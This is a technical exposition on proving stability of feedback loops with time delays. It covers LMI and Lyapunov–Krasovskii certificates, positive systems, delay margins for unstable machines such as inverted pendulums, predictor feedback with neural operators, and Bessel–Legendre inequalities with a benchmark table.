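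‖Q^(1/2) (iωI − A0)⁻¹A1 Q^(−1/2)‖ < 1 for every ω,

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. One can think of Q as a way of measuring the length of a state vector. In that measure, every oscillation has to shrink on each trip round the loop. The spectral radius never exceeds such a norm, and at any single frequency a suitable Q brings the norm as close to the radius as we like. But the LMI needs one Q that works at all frequencies. With one state, Q cancels out, so the problem can't arise.

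Humpherys gives a two-state example with

A0 = [−3, 3; −3, −1] and A1 = c · [1, −0.5; −0.5, −0.5],

where semicolons separate the rows and c sets the strength of the delayed term. From the values in that paper one can work out how large c may be before each test fails. The table also includes two cruder tests. The small-gain test is the norm condition with Q equal to the identity. Mori's criterion, which Scholl (2024) discusses in *Stability in Time-Delay Systems*, requires the largest eigenvalue of (A0 + A0ᵀ)/2 plus the norm of A1 to be negative.

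| Test | Certifies every delay for c up to about |
|---|---|
| Mori's criterion | 0.87 |
| Small gain | 1.99 |
| LMI | 2.21 |
| Exact test | 3.68 |

At c = 2.5, for instance, the loop is stable for every delay, but no P and S exist. The LMI is stricter than necessary because a common Q must also make signals shrink when they pass through the loop at one frequency and then at another. This can't happen in the loop itself, because a constant delay never converts one frequency into another.

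The gap is sometimes smaller. Li, Gao and Gu use a four-state example in which the delayed matrix is multiplied by β. For β up to 1.15057, the LMI proves stability for every delay. The true limit is 1.21955, about 6% higher. When they split the frequencies into two bands and allowed a different matrix in each, they reached the true limit to five decimals, with 58 unknowns instead of 20. They prove that subdividing in this way eventually establishes stability for every strongly delay-independently stable loop.

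A solver may fail to find P and S because none exist or because of numerical trouble, and Humpherys shows how to tell which. In 2004 Erik Verriest asked for a description of the loops that satisfy this LMI without reference to matrices like P and S. Humpherys proved one, and the program Lean checked the proof. If A0 is Hurwitz and the LMI has no solution, a list of at most n² + 1 frequencies and directions can always show this, where n is the number of states. Two frequencies are enough in the two-state example.

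The plain LMI remains popular despite the gap. As Li, Gao and Gu note, it takes little computation, and engineers can adapt it to harder problems, such as designing the controller instead of only checking it.

### Positive systems need no delay test

The question is much easier for positive systems, whose state stays nonnegative if its history is nonnegative, as with amounts of liquid, populations or concentrations. According to *Sign properties of Metzler matrices with applications* (2015), the linear loop is positive at every delay exactly when A0 is a Metzler matrix (its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative) and all entries of A1 are nonnegative. Such a loop is stable for every delay if A0 + A1 is Hurwitz, that is, if the loop is stable without delay.

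Suppose two tanks exchange water through long pipes. Tank 1 loses water at a rate of 2x₁, half of it down a drain and half into a pipe to tank 2. Tank 2 loses x₂, all of it into a pipe to tank 1. The water spends τ seconds in either pipe, so

x₁'(t) = −2x₁(t) + x₂(t−τ) and x₂'(t) = −x₂(t) + x₁(t−τ).

The system is stable without delay if and only if there is a vector v with positive entries for which every entry of (A0 + A1)v is negative. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014) restates this known result. Here v = (2, 3) works, since the entries of (A0 + A1)v are −2·2 + 3 = −1 and 2 − 3 = −1.

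This v also proves stability with delay. The argument applies to any history in which tank 1 holds at most 2 units and tank 2 at most 3. If tank 1 reaches 2, its level changes at a rate of at most −2·2 + 3 = −1, because the inflow from tank 2 is at most 3, however long ago it left. If tank 2 reaches 3, its level changes at a rate of at most −3 + 2 = −1. Neither tank can therefore exceed its limit, whatever the delay.

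*On Delay-independent Stability of a class of Nonlinear Positive Time-delay Systems* (Bokharaie and Mason, 2013) proves that the levels tend to zero by using the fact that more water at the start never leads to less water later. The solution that starts from the constant history v converges to an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is zero. Every other nonnegative history lies below some multiple of v, so its solution also converges to zero. In a linear system, this extends to histories with negative values, because each is the difference of two nonnegative histories.

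The argument barely depends on the delay being constant. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* proves the same equivalence for any bounded varying delay, and *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems* (2014) extends it to some delays that grow without bound. Delay still slows these systems. The tanks settle at a rate of 0.38 per second without delay, but only about 0.03 per second when τ is 10 s.

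Few feedback controllers produce a positive system, because a controller usually subtracts a multiple of the error and so puts negative entries into A1. In the (a, b) plane, stable positive systems fill only the upper half of the left-hand wedge. Other loops can still be compared with a positive system. Replacing the off-diagonal entries of A0 and all entries of A1 by their absolute values gives a positive system whose states bound the sizes of the original states. If the sum of the two new matrices is Hurwitz, the original loop is therefore stable for every delay. The test is crude with several states (it fails for Humpherys's A0 even with no delayed term), but it also works for nonlinear systems, given bounds on how strongly each state affects the others. *Delay-Independent Stability of Nonlinear Delay Differential Equations via Isospectral Reduction* (2025) proves a result of this type,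 in which a delay-free condition on a sum of matrices guarantees a single equilibrium that attracts all solutions exponentially.

### Several unrelated delays

A machine with several sensors may have a different delay on each channel:

x'(t) = A0x(t) + A1x(t−τ₁) + … + Amx(t−τm).

Yanchuk and colleagues extend their criterion to this case, with every delay free to take any value. A0 must be Hurwitz, the sum of all the matrices must be nonsingular, and

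A0 + e^(iφ₁)A1 + … + e^(iφm)Am

must have no nonzero imaginary eigenvalue for any combination of phases. This is still exact, but the combinations multiply. With six delays and a thousand values for each phase, there are 10^18 matrices to check, which would take about 30,000 years at a million per second.

In *Complexity Issues in Robust Stability of Linear Delay-Differential Systems*, Toker and Özbay (1996) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a linear system is stable for every combination of delays, or for every combination in which each delay lies in a known interval. They used the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of numbers meets a target. A stability test that was always fast and correct would also solve knapsack problems quickly, along with every other problem in the class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can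 do this.

The theorem is about the worst case as the problem grows, and it doesn't apply to a single delay. With a single delay, we can find the phases at which eigenvalues cross the axis by solving a matrix eigenvalue problem of size 2n², which takes polynomial time. Delays that are whole multiples of a common delay also need only one phase. With two or three unrelated delays, checking a grid of phases is often still practical.

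Many loops with a large number of delays are easy as well. A one-state loop with real coefficients is strongly stable for every combination of delays exactly when a0 + |a1| + … + |am| is negative, since the worst case is simply the one in which all the delayed terms push the same way. For a positive system it is enough that the sum of all the matrices is Hurwitz. Chen and Niculescu, in *Robust Stability of Quasipolynomials*, describe another easy class, in which the characteristic equation has the form

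a0(s) + a1(s)e^(−sτ₁) + … + am(s)e^(−sτm) = 0,

with polynomials a0 to am and no products of different delay factors. Apart from two simple conditions, on the roots of a0 and on s = 0, one only has to check that |a1(iω)| + … + |am(iω)| is less than |a0(iω)| for every positive ω. That takes a single sweep, however many delays there are.

Some stability certificates can be computed quickly even though the exact problem is NP-hard. Adding one integral to V for each delay, with its own matrix S, gives an LMI whose size grows only moderately with the number of delays. If the LMI has a solution, the loop is stable for every combination of constant delays. But unless P = NP, any such test that runs in polynomial time must fail to certify some loops that are stable for all these delays.

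## How much delay can a controller of an unstable machine tolerate?

A machine that is unstable without feedback can't have a delay-independent certificate if every measurement reaches the controller late. The gain matrix K then appears only in the delayed matrix A1 = BK. Stability at every delay requires A0 to be Hurwitz, as the exact test showed, but no choice of K changes A0.

Training a neural-network controller doesn't change A0 either. If the network Φ is smooth and has Jacobian J at the target, the loop behaves near the target like a linear one with the same A0 and with A1 = BJC. So if A0 has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, small deviations grow whenever the delay is long enough, however the network was trained.

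A recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory ξ, meets the same obstacle. Near the target, with y = Cx as the measurement, the loop is

x'(t) = A x(t) + B(Hξ(t) + J y(t−τ)) and ξ'(t) = Fξ(t) + G y(t−τ).

The undelayed matrix for the pair (x, ξ) is [A, BH; 0, F]. Because of the zero block, its eigenvalues are those of A and F, so the unstable ones remain.

This excludes every fixed smooth control rule with a finite memory, but not rules that change with time. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) cites proofs that a linear controller with periodically varying gains can be designed to tolerate delays up to any finite bound.

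### Vehicles that move freely

A hovering drone doesn't run away by itself, but if we shift it by a metre, the forces on it stay the same and nothing pushes it back. A0 therefore maps a pure shift to zero, so it has a zero eigenvalue and is not Hurwitz. By the exact test of Yanchuk and colleagues, position control of any free-moving vehicle through a delayed camera then has a finite critical delay, like the π/(2k) of the one-state drone.

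There is an exception, because a zero eigenvalue is a borderline case. A network with zero slope at the target, such as Φ(y) = −y³, gives x'(t) = −x(t−τ)³. Its effective gain is tiny near the target, and the drone settles for every constant delay if it starts close enough. But exponential stability at every delay remains impossible. The drone takes about 150 s to go from 10 cm to 5 cm from the target, and four times as long to halve the distance again.

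An undelayed inner loop removes the limit on network delay. Suppose the machine obeys x' = x + u, where u is the sum of −3x(t) from a fast onboard sensor and −x(t−τ) from a slow network. The loop becomes x'(t) = −2x(t) − x(t−τ), which is stable for every network delay τ. The inner loop must act on whatever is unstable or free to drift. A drone that levels itself and regulates its speed with onboard sensors still has a zero eigenvalue for position, so it also needs a fast position measurement. Real inner loops also have a short delay, which must stay below its own bound.

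### One unstable state

Now let all feedback be late, with u(t) = −k x(t−τ):

x'(t) = x(t) − k x(t−τ).

Without control, a deviation grows by a factor of e every second. The gain k must exceed 1 to overcome this growth, and the formula for one state gives the critical delay arccos(1/k)/√(k² − 1). With 1/k = cos θ, this becomes θ/tan θ, which is below 1 and falls as k rises. The table compares this delay with the critical delay of the drone, which has no growth to overcome. The last column gives the offset that remains when a constant disturbance adds 1 to x'.

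| Gain k | Critical delay, x' = x + u | Critical delay, drone | Remaining offset, x' = x + u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.97 s | 1.50 s | 20 |
| 2 | 0.60 s | 0.79 s | 1 |
| 5 | 0.28 s | 0.31 s | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.08 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 |

The critical delay approaches 1 s as k falls towards 1, but a controller near that limit is nearly useless. At k = 1.05, a small disturbance pushes the machine far from its target, and a motor 5% weaker than expected makes the loop unstable even without delay. At high gains, the machine's own growth has little effect, and both critical delays are close to π/(2k).

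If a machine's deviations grow at a rate p instead of 1, the longest tolerable delay is 1/p seconds, about 1.4 times the time a deviation takes to double.

For small deviations, a smooth network has the same critical delay as a linear controller with the network's slope at the target. For example, Φ(y) = −2.5 tanh(2y) has slope −5 there, so its critical delay is 0.28 s. A network with slope −20 would tolerate only 0.08 s. A flatter network tolerates more delay, but its slope must still exceed 1 in size. At the remote car's delay of 500 ms, this machine would need a slope between 1 and about 2.5 in size. With several states, the slope is no longer a single number, and one has to compute the critical delay from A0 and BJC.

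### What linear controllers with memory can gain

A controller that also uses earlier measurements can estimate how fast the state is changing, and so tolerate more delay. Middleton and Miller asked how large the critical delay can be with any linear controller whose rule doesn't change with time. For a machine with one input and one output, they proved that there is a finite limit exactly when the machine has an unstable eigenvalue other than zero, counting undamped oscillations as unstable. If the only unstable eigenvalue is zero, as for the drone, a gentle enough controller can tolerate delays up to any chosen finite bound, but no single controller of this kind works for all bounds.

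If the machine has a real eigenvalue p > 0, the critical delay can't exceed 2/p. The proof replaces the delay by the factor (c − s)/(c + s), which, like a delay, changes the phase of an oscillation without changing its size. For very large c the factor has almost no effect, and the loop stays stable. At c = p it cancels the machine's unstable eigenvalue from the feedback path, so no controller can stop the growth. The loop must therefore sustain an oscillation at some c > p. If its frequency is ω, the factor delays its phase by 2 arctan(ω/c). An actual delay of (2/ω) arctan(ω/c) shifts the phase by the same amount, so it would sustain the same oscillation. Since arctan(ω/c) < ω/c, this delay is less than 2/c, which is less than 2/p.

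For x' = x + u the limit is 2 s, twice what a fixed gain can reach. Controllers can get arbitrarily close to the limit if p is the only unstable eigenvalue and the machine doesn't initially respond in the wrong direction. Middleton and Miller warn that their near-optimal controllers are not meant for practical use. In their worked example, such controllers had a very poor gain margin, so a slight error in feedback strength destabilises the loop.

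*Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) restates the limits for other machines. An undamped oscillator can tolerate at most one full period of delay. A machine that first responds in the wrong direction has a right-half-plane zero, z. If z is larger than p, the limit drops to 2/p − 2/z, which falls to zero as z approaches p. The best possible critical delay is unknown in general, so Ringh and colleagues compute values that some controller is sure to reach. In one example with p = 0.1081 and z = 10, these values approach the upper limit of about 18.3 s.

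### Balancing a stick

The standard test case is an inverted pendulum, such as a stick on a moving cart. If φ is its angle from vertical, and the controller feeds back the delayed angle and its rate of change, then for small angles

φ''(t) = p²φ(t) − k₁φ(t−τ) − k₂φ'(t−τ).

Without control the stick falls at a rate p, which is √(3g/(2L)) for a uniform stick of length L under gravity g. The critical delay depends on k₁ and k₂, and *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) derives its largest value from a triple root of the characteristic equation

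s² − p² + (k₁ + k₂s)e^(−sτ) = 0.

Here the triple root lies at s = 0. Expanding the left side in powers of s and setting the first three coefficients to zero gives k₁ = p², k₂ = k₁τ and 1 − k₂τ + k₁τ²/2 = 0, so τ = √2/p. As the delay grows towards this value, the region of stabilising gains shrinks to a single point.

*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the length of the shortest stick that such a controller can balance as (3/4)gτ². This is about 12 cm at the folding robot's delay of 127 ms and 1.84 m at the remote car's 500 ms. Errors in the gains raise this limit steeply. For a delay of about 0.3 s, the paper calculates a shortest length of 0.71 m with perfect gains, but if the gain on the angle may be wrong by 10%, it can guarantee stability only for sticks of at least 1.67 m.

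Kovacs and colleagues also tested 27 people, who balanced a simulated stick by moving a computer mouse. The delay was about 0.39 s to begin with, including 0.27 s of reaction time, and the computer added up to 0.3 s more. The shortest stick that people could balance grew roughly with the square of the delay, as the formula predicts (the fit was good for 21 of the 27). Every participant's shortest stick was longer than the theoretical minimum. The experiment can't show why, but they calculate that average errors of up to 14% in the response to angle alone, or 40% in the response to speed alone, would account for the difference.

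What the controller measures also matters. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) reports that balancing a stick while looking at a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while looking at its tip. More sensors can supply better information, but Stepan points out in *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing* that more complicated sensory systems bring longer delays.

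For a stick of 1 m, feedback of angle and speed works for delays up to 0.37 s, and Middleton and Miller's limit of 2/p is 0.52 s. *On the admissible control-loop delay for the inverted pendulum* (2022) reaches √6/p, or 0.64 s, by also feeding back acceleration and adding a separately chosen extra delay to each signal. This does not contradict the 2/p limit, because the designer chooses the parameters for one particular delay, whereas 2/p applies to a controller that must work at every delay from zero up to its maximum. *A closed-loop LTI SISO system with an unstable open-loop plant* makes the same distinction in its full title, which states that such a system "can be stabilized for delays larger than its theoretical delay-margin upper bound".

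### Predicting the present state

Predictor feedback takes this idea furthest. The controller knows an old state and the commands it has issued since, and from these it can calculate the present state with a model. For x' = x + u the calculation is

x(t) = e^τ x(t−τ) + ∫ e^(t−s) u(s) ds,

with the integral running from t−τ to t. The first term is what the old state would have become without control, and the integral adds the effect of the commands. It is the continuous version of the sum with which the stepwise drone worked out its position. If the controller then applies u(t) = −k x(t), the loop becomes x' = (1 − k)x, as if there were no delay. With an exact model and an exactly known delay this works for any τ, including delays beyond 2 s.

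Middleton and Miller's theorem still applies to the predictor, because it covers linear controllers with infinite-dimensional memory. A predictor built for a delay of 3 s must therefore be unstable at some shorter delay. It can support a certificate for a range of delays around 3 s, but not for all delays from zero to 3 s.

How wide that range is depends on the delay. If the predictor assumes a delay h and the true one is τ, the characteristic equation of the loop is

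s + k − 1 + k e^h (e^(−sτ) − e^(−sh)) = 0.

When the two delays are equal, the last term is zero. Otherwise its size at s = iω is at most k e^h |τ − h| |ω|, while the size of iω + k − 1 exceeds |ω|. So no root can reach the imaginary axis as long as |τ − h| is at most e^(−h)/k. With k = 2, this guarantees stability for delay errors up to 0.18 s at h = 1 s, 0.07 s at 2 s and 0.025 s at 3 s. The bound is slightly conservative (at h = 1 s, the true limit is just under 0.2 s), but the true limit also shrinks as the delay grows, so we have to know a longer delay more precisely.

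Errors in the model grow in the same way. If the machine's growth rate is 1 and the model uses 1.1, the factor applied to the old measurement is 11% too large at a delay of 1 s and 35% too large at 3 s. Disturbances that have not yet shown up in a measurement do more harm. With k = 2, a constant push that leaves an offset of 1 cm without delay leaves an offset of 4.4 cm at a delay of 1 s and 13.8 cm at 2 s.

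Actuator strength also limits the tolerable delay. Suppose commands can't exceed 2.5 in magnitude, as with the tanh network above, and a gust displaces the machine from rest at its target. The displacement grows by a factor of e^τ in the τ seconds before any controller's response can take effect. If it then exceeds 2.5, even the strongest command can't bring the machine back. The machine can therefore recover only from initial displacements below 2.5e^(−τ), which is 1.95 at a delay of 0.25 s and 0.34 at 2 s.

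In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) compared prediction with plain delayed feedback for a 90 cm stick and a delay of 230 ms. A perfect predictor was stable over a much larger range of gains, but they note that sensor errors, an imperfect model and motor noise make perfect prediction impossible. When they fitted both models to recordings of 31 people, plain delayed feedback matched better. *Delayed closed-loop neurostimulation for the treatment of pathological brain rhythms* reports that, in simulations of an electrical brain stimulator, a predictor considerably reduced the effect of delay but could compensate for only about 10 ms.

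### Neural networks as predictors

For a nonlinear machine, there is usually no formula for the prediction, so the controller has to solve a differential equation numerically every time it issues a command, which takes time. A neural operator, a network that maps one function to another, can replace this calculation. Its input is the record of recent commands, and its output is the predicted trajectory. A conventional control law still turns the prediction into a command.

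Bhan, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Operators for Predictor Feedback Control of Nonlinear Delay Systems*, treated a known delay. They proved that a sufficiently accurate neural operator exists and that it makes the loop semiglobally practically stable. "Practically" means that the state ends up near the target, at a distance that depends on the prediction error. "Semiglobally" means that the set of permitted starting states can be as large as desired, though a larger set requires a more accurate network. They demonstrated the method on a simulated five-link robot arm.

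Bhan, Krstic and Shi (2025), in *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays*, extended the theory to a constant delay that is unknown but lies within known limits. Their controller continually updates an estimate of the delay and feeds it to the neural operator. They assume the designer already has a control law that would make the machine globally exponentially stable without delay, and that the machine's equations satisfy certain growth conditions.

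The loop is provably semiglobally practically stable if sensors can measure the commands on their way to the machine. If they can't, the result is only local and holds only if the starting state, the recent commands and the first estimate of the delay are all close enough to their ideal values. The local result is the relevant one for most robots, because a robot's computer can store every command it sends but can't determine which have already taken effect if the delay is unknown.

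In both results, the bound on the final distance from the target has one term for the prediction error and another for the width of the range of possible delays, so it stays above zero when the delay is uncertain, even if the network predicts perfectly. The theorems also require the prediction error to stay below a threshold for every state, command history and delay in a bounded set. Bhan and colleagues prove that a network meeting this requirement exists, but not that a particular trained network meets it. They acknowledge that the threshold in the local result may be too small to reach in practice.

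Their main simulation controls two interacting proteins through an inlet pipe, with a true delay of 1 and a first estimate of 2. They trained the network in about 10 minutes on 5,000 examples from a numerical predictor. The second protein's concentration settled at 5.39 instead of the intended 5.25, and it ended farther from the target when they stopped the network's training early. A second simulation, of microorganisms growing in a tank, also remained stable. In the protein example, the network was 15 times as fast as the numerical predictor at the finest step size and about 3 times as fast at the coarsest. The numerical predictor could not keep the loop stable at the coarsest step size.

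## How is stability proved up to a delay bound?

The delay-independent LMI fails for the drone because it treats x(t−τ) as an arbitrary vector, unrelated to x(t). In reality, a state can't change much in a short time. Delay-dependent certificates exploit this through the identity

x(t−τ) = x(t) − ∫ x'(s) ds,

with the integral running from t−τ to t. Substituting it into the linear loop gives

x'(t) = (A0 + A1) x(t) − A1 ∫ x'(s) ds.

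Without the integral, this is the delay-free loop, which is stable if A0 + A1 is Hurwitz. The integral acts like a disturbance. It adds up the velocity over only τ seconds, so it is small when τ is small.

### The delay as a small disturbance

For the drone, the rewritten loop is x' = −k x + k w, where w is the integral of x' over the last τ seconds. We can treat this as two blocks that feed each other. The drone turns w into a velocity x', and the integral turns x' back into w. A block's gain is the largest factor by which it can multiply a signal's size, where size is the square root of the integral of the signal's square over time. By the small-gain theorem, a loop of two stable blocks is stable if the product of their gains is below 1, because every signal then shrinks on each trip round the loop.

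At frequency ω, the drone multiplies the size of w by kω/√(ω² + k²), which never exceeds k. The integral multiplies the size of x' by 2|sin(ωτ/2)|/ω, which never exceeds τ. *Bessel inequality for robust stability analysis of time-delay system* (Gouaisbaut, Ariba and colleagues, 2016) also starts from this second bound. The product of the two gains is therefore at most kτ, so the loop is stable if kτ < 1. With k = 5 per second, this proves stability for delays below 0.2 s, while the true limit, kτ < π/2, allows delays up to 0.314 s.

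Much of the loss comes from combining two worst cases that never occur at the same frequency. The drone's gain approaches k only at very high frequencies, and the integral's gain reaches τ only at zero frequency. If we multiply the two gains at each frequency, the product stays below 1 for kτ up to about 1.477. The rest of the loss comes from ignoring the signals' phases. The frequency-by-frequency calculation requires both blocks to be linear with constant coefficients, so it would not apply if a neural network replaced the gain k.

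### Building a functional term by term

A Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional can use more information about the delay. A linear loop is exponentially stable if the functional V is at least a positive multiple of |x(t)|², is at most a multiple of the largest value of |x|² in the history, and decreases at a rate of at least some positive multiple of |x(t)|².

In the drone example, x' = −ky, where x is x(t) and y is x(t−τ). We have already seen two of the terms: the present energy px², which changes at the rate −2pkxy, and q times the integral of x² over the last τ seconds, which changes at the rate q(x² − y²). These two alone give the delay-independent LMI, so we need a third term that penalises a large difference between x and y.

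That term is a double integral of the squared velocity,

rτ ∫ ∫ x'(s)² ds dθ,

in which s runs from θ to t and θ runs from t−τ to t. It is a weighted sum of recent squared velocities. The newest has the weight rτ², and the weight falls steadily to zero as a velocity reaches the age τ. The derivative is

rτ² x'(t)² − rτ ∫ x'(s)² ds,

where the integral again covers the last τ seconds. The positive part is simple, because x'(t) = −ky. The negative part is what we wanted, but it depends on the velocity at every moment in the window, and an LMI can handle only a finite list of variables. We therefore have to replace the integral by something smaller that depends on finitely many numbers.

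Jensen's inequality is the simplest way to do this. The mean of a squared quantity is at least the square of its mean, and the mean velocity over the window is (x − y)/τ, so

τ ∫ x'(s)² ds ≥ (x − y)².

Altogether, dV/dt is at most

−2pkxy + q(x² − y²) + rτ²k²y² − r(x − y)².

Choosing p = r/k cancels the xy terms and leaves (q − r)x² + (τ²k²r − q − r)y². Both coefficients are negative if q < r and (kτ)² < 1 + q/r. Since q can be as close to r as we like, this proves stability for kτ < √2, or about 1.414. Dropping the q term gives kτ < 1, the small-gain result. The bound improves because the delayed signal is exactly as large as the original, a fact the small-gain argument did not use.

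With k = 5 per second and τ = 0.25 s, for example, p = 0.2, q = 0.8 and r = 1 give the coefficients −0.2 and −0.2375. The same p, q and r certify the drone's stability for every constant delay up to 0.25 s, because τ appears only in the second coefficient, which becomes more negative as τ shrinks.

With several states, the unknowns p, q and r become positive definite matrices P, S and R. The condition is that the matrix

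[A0ᵀP + PA0 + S − R, PA1 + R; A1ᵀP + R, −S − R] + τ²[A0, A1]ᵀR[A0, A1]

is negative definite, which is an LMI for any fixed τ.

### Better bounds on the leftover integral

Jensen's inequality is exact only if the velocity is constant throughout the window. Suppose the window lasts 1 s and the velocity rises steadily from 0 to 2 m/s. The integral of the squared velocity is 4/3, but Jensen's bound is only 1 because it leaves out the effect of the acceleration.

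Legendre polynomials recover what is missing. They are a constant, a straight line, a parabola and so on, chosen so that the product of any two different ones integrates to zero over the window. Any velocity profile can therefore be split into a constant part, a linear part and further parts, and the integral of its square is the sum of the integrals for the separate parts. Bessel's inequality states that keeping only some of the parts gives a lower bound. Applied to the leftover integral, this gives the Bessel–Legendre inequality, which El Haskouki and Gernandt (2026), in *Dissipativity properties of a class of nonlinear time-delay systems via Bessel-Legendre inequalities*, write in essentially this form:

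τ ∫ x'ᵀRx' ds ≥ v₀ᵀRv₀ + 3v₁ᵀRv₁ + 5v₂ᵀRv₂ + … + (2N+1)v_NᵀRv_N.

The first three vectors are

- v₀ = x(t) − x(t−τ),
- v₁ = x(t) + x(t−τ) − 2m₀,
- v₂ = x(t) − x(t−τ) − 6m₁.

Here m₀ is the average of x over the window, and m₁ is a weighted average whose weights rise linearly from −1 at the oldest moment to 1 at the present. Order N = 0 is Jensen's inequality, and N = 1 is the Wirtinger-based inequality, which *Wirtinger-based integral inequality* derived from Fourier theory. In the example with steady acceleration, v₁ is 1/3, so the extra term 3v₁² is 1/3 and the bound becomes exact.

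How much this helps depends on the oscillation that the loop would sustain at its critical delay. For the drone, the window at that delay covers a quarter of a cycle. Jensen's bound captures 81% of the leftover integral, and the Wirtinger-based bound (order 1) captures 99%. For the earlier two-state loop, whose critical delay is 6.1726, the window covers 43% of a cycle, and the velocity varies much more within it. Jensen's bound captures 52% of the integral, the order-1 bound captures 94%, and the order-2 bound captures 99.7%.

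A better inequality doesn't improve the delay bound unless V is enlarged too. An LMI treats m₀ as a free variable, so it has to hold even when m₀ is halfway between x(t) and x(t−τ), where v₁ is zero and only Jensen's bound remains. Replacing x(t)ᵀPx(t) with a quadratic form in x(t) and the integral of x over the window fixes this. The integral changes at the rate x(t) − x(t−τ), so the derivative of V then relates m₀ to the loop's dynamics. For the drone, the enlarged functional with the Wirtinger-based inequality proves stability for kτ up to about 1.567, compared with a true limit of 1.571.

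One of El Haskouki and Gernandt's examples contains such a certificate with explicit numbers. Leaving out its second state gives the drone's loop with k = 1 per second and τ = 1.5 s, just beyond the reach of Jensen's inequality. Write I for the integral of x over the window. The functional is

V = (3x² + 5(I − 2x)²)/64 + (29/128) ∫ x² ds + (1.5/16) ∫ ∫ x'² ds dθ,

and its derivative is at most −zᵀKz/128, where z lists x(t), x(t−τ) and m₀, and

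K = [43, 42, −63; 42, 43, −63; −63, −63, 96].

K is positive definite because its leading determinants, 43, 85 and 222, are all positive. El Haskouki and Gernandt prove that no choice of matrices works at order 0 for their full example.

Their other example is nonlinear:

x'(t) = −d(x(t)) x(t) − x(t−2.5) + u(t)/10,

where the damping d varies between 0.6 and 0.65 with the state, and u is an external input. If d were fixed at 0.6, Jensen's inequality would prove stability for delays up to 2.24, and the critical delay would be 2.77, so 2.5 lies in the gap. They prove a property called scattering passivity, which limits the total squared output to the total squared input plus a constant set by the starting history. Order 2 succeeds. Order 1 fails whatever functions and numbers one chooses, because their nonlinear functional does not combine x(t) with m₀ in the way described above. The failure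 proof uses an oscillation in which m₀ is exactly halfway between x(t) and x(t−τ).

### The two-state benchmark

The table lists published delay bounds for the two-state loop. Those for orders 1 to 4 come from Gyurkovics and Takács (2016), *Multiple integral inequalities and stability analysis of time delay systems*, and the rest come from a comparison by Gouaisbaut and colleagues. The numbers of unknowns come from their formulas, evaluated for two states. A "single delay" method tests one value of τ at a time, and a "range" method covers an interval of constant delays.

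| Method | Type | Delay bound | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen (order 0) | range | 4.472 | 9 |
| Functional published in 2011 | range | 4.97 | 286 |
| Functional published in 2010 | range | 5.02 | 108 |
| Integral quadratic constraints, 2007 | range | 6.1107 | 33 |
| Discretised complete functional, level 1 | single delay | 6.053 | 27 |
| Discretised complete functional, level 4 | single delay | 6.163 | 93 |
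| Wirtinger-based (order 1) | single delay | 6.0593 | 16 |
| Bessel–Legendre, order 2 | single delay | 6.1689 | 27 |
| Bessel–Legendre, order 3 | single delay | 6.1725 | 42 |
| Bessel–Legendre, order 4 | single delay | 6.1726 | 61 |
| Exact value | | 6.1726 | |

The methods from 2010 and 2011 used many more unknowns than order 1 but gave much smaller delay bounds. *Hierarchy of LMI conditions for the stability analysis of time delay systems*, which introduced the Legendre conditions, describes the usual approach of the time as designing ever more complicated functionals and then applying Jensen's inequality. The table suggests that the effort would have been better spent on improving the inequality than on complicating the functionals.

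Gyurkovics and Takács combined both kinds of improvement, adding triple and higher integrals to V as well as more polynomials. For a given number of polynomials, the extra integrals usually left the bound unchanged. In one case, with three polynomials, enough extra integrals raised the bound to 6.17258, but this took 72 unknowns, while four polynomials reached the same value with 61.

Each single-delay row covers only one delay, but a delay-dependent certificate must cover every shorter delay too. Gyurkovics and Takács show how to cover a range of constant delays. After a standard rearrangement, the matrices in their conditions are affine in τ, so if the same P, S and R satisfy the conditions at both ends of an interval, they satisfy them for every delay in between. If no single set of matrices works for the whole range, one can divide it into shorter intervals and certify each separately.

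Testing single delays is also useful when a loop is unstable without delay. Gyurkovics and Takács include such an oscillator,

x''(t) = 0.1x'(t) − 2x(t) + x(t−τ),

whose damping has the wrong sign. The delayed term steadies it for delays between about 0.1002 and 1.718. Order 1 confirms stability from 0.1006 to 1.541, and order 2 from 0.1002 to 1.712. No range that starts at zero could be certified.

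### Do the conditions ever become exact?

In the benchmark, the bounds approach the exact value as the order rises. *On the necessity of sufficient LMI conditions for time-delay systems* (Bajodek, Seuret and Gouaisbaut, 2022) proves that this happens for every linear loop with one constant delay, using a variant of the functional that weights past states instead of past velocities. If the loop is exponentially stable at a given delay, the LMI has a solution at some order and at every higher order.

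The proof starts from the fact that every stable loop of this kind has a complete functional, whose derivative along the motion is a negative quadratic expression chosen in advance. This functional contains a matrix function U(θ), which can be calculated from A0, A1 and τ but is too complicated to use directly in an LMI. Bajodek and colleagues replace U with a Legendre polynomial approximation, which gives a functional of the form that the LMI searches over. The approximation error changes the derivative, but the error tends to zero as the order rises, so at a high enough order it is too small to make the derivative positive anywhere.

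They also derive a formula for an order at which the LMI must have a solution if the loop is exponentially stable. Finding no solution at that order therefore proves that the loop is not exponentially stable, but finding none at a lower order does not. The formula gives enormous orders. For x'(t) = x(t) − 2x(t−τ), the critical delay is 0.6046. At a delay of 0.5, the formula requires order 10⁸, although order 1 already proves stability up to 0.577. At a delay of 1, the loop is unstable, but proving this by showing that the LMI has no solution would require order 10¹⁰. The matrix P alone would then have about 5 × 10¹⁹ unknowns.

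The formula is so pessimistic because it multiplies several worst-case estimates. The required order grows at least exponentially with the delay, and it grows without bound as the loop approaches the edge of stability. The companion paper *Order of Legendre-LMI conditions to assess stability of time-delay systems* (2022) greatly reduces the guaranteed order by using the extremely fast convergence of Legendre approximations of a smooth function. It still describes the order as very large, and much lower orders were enough in its example.

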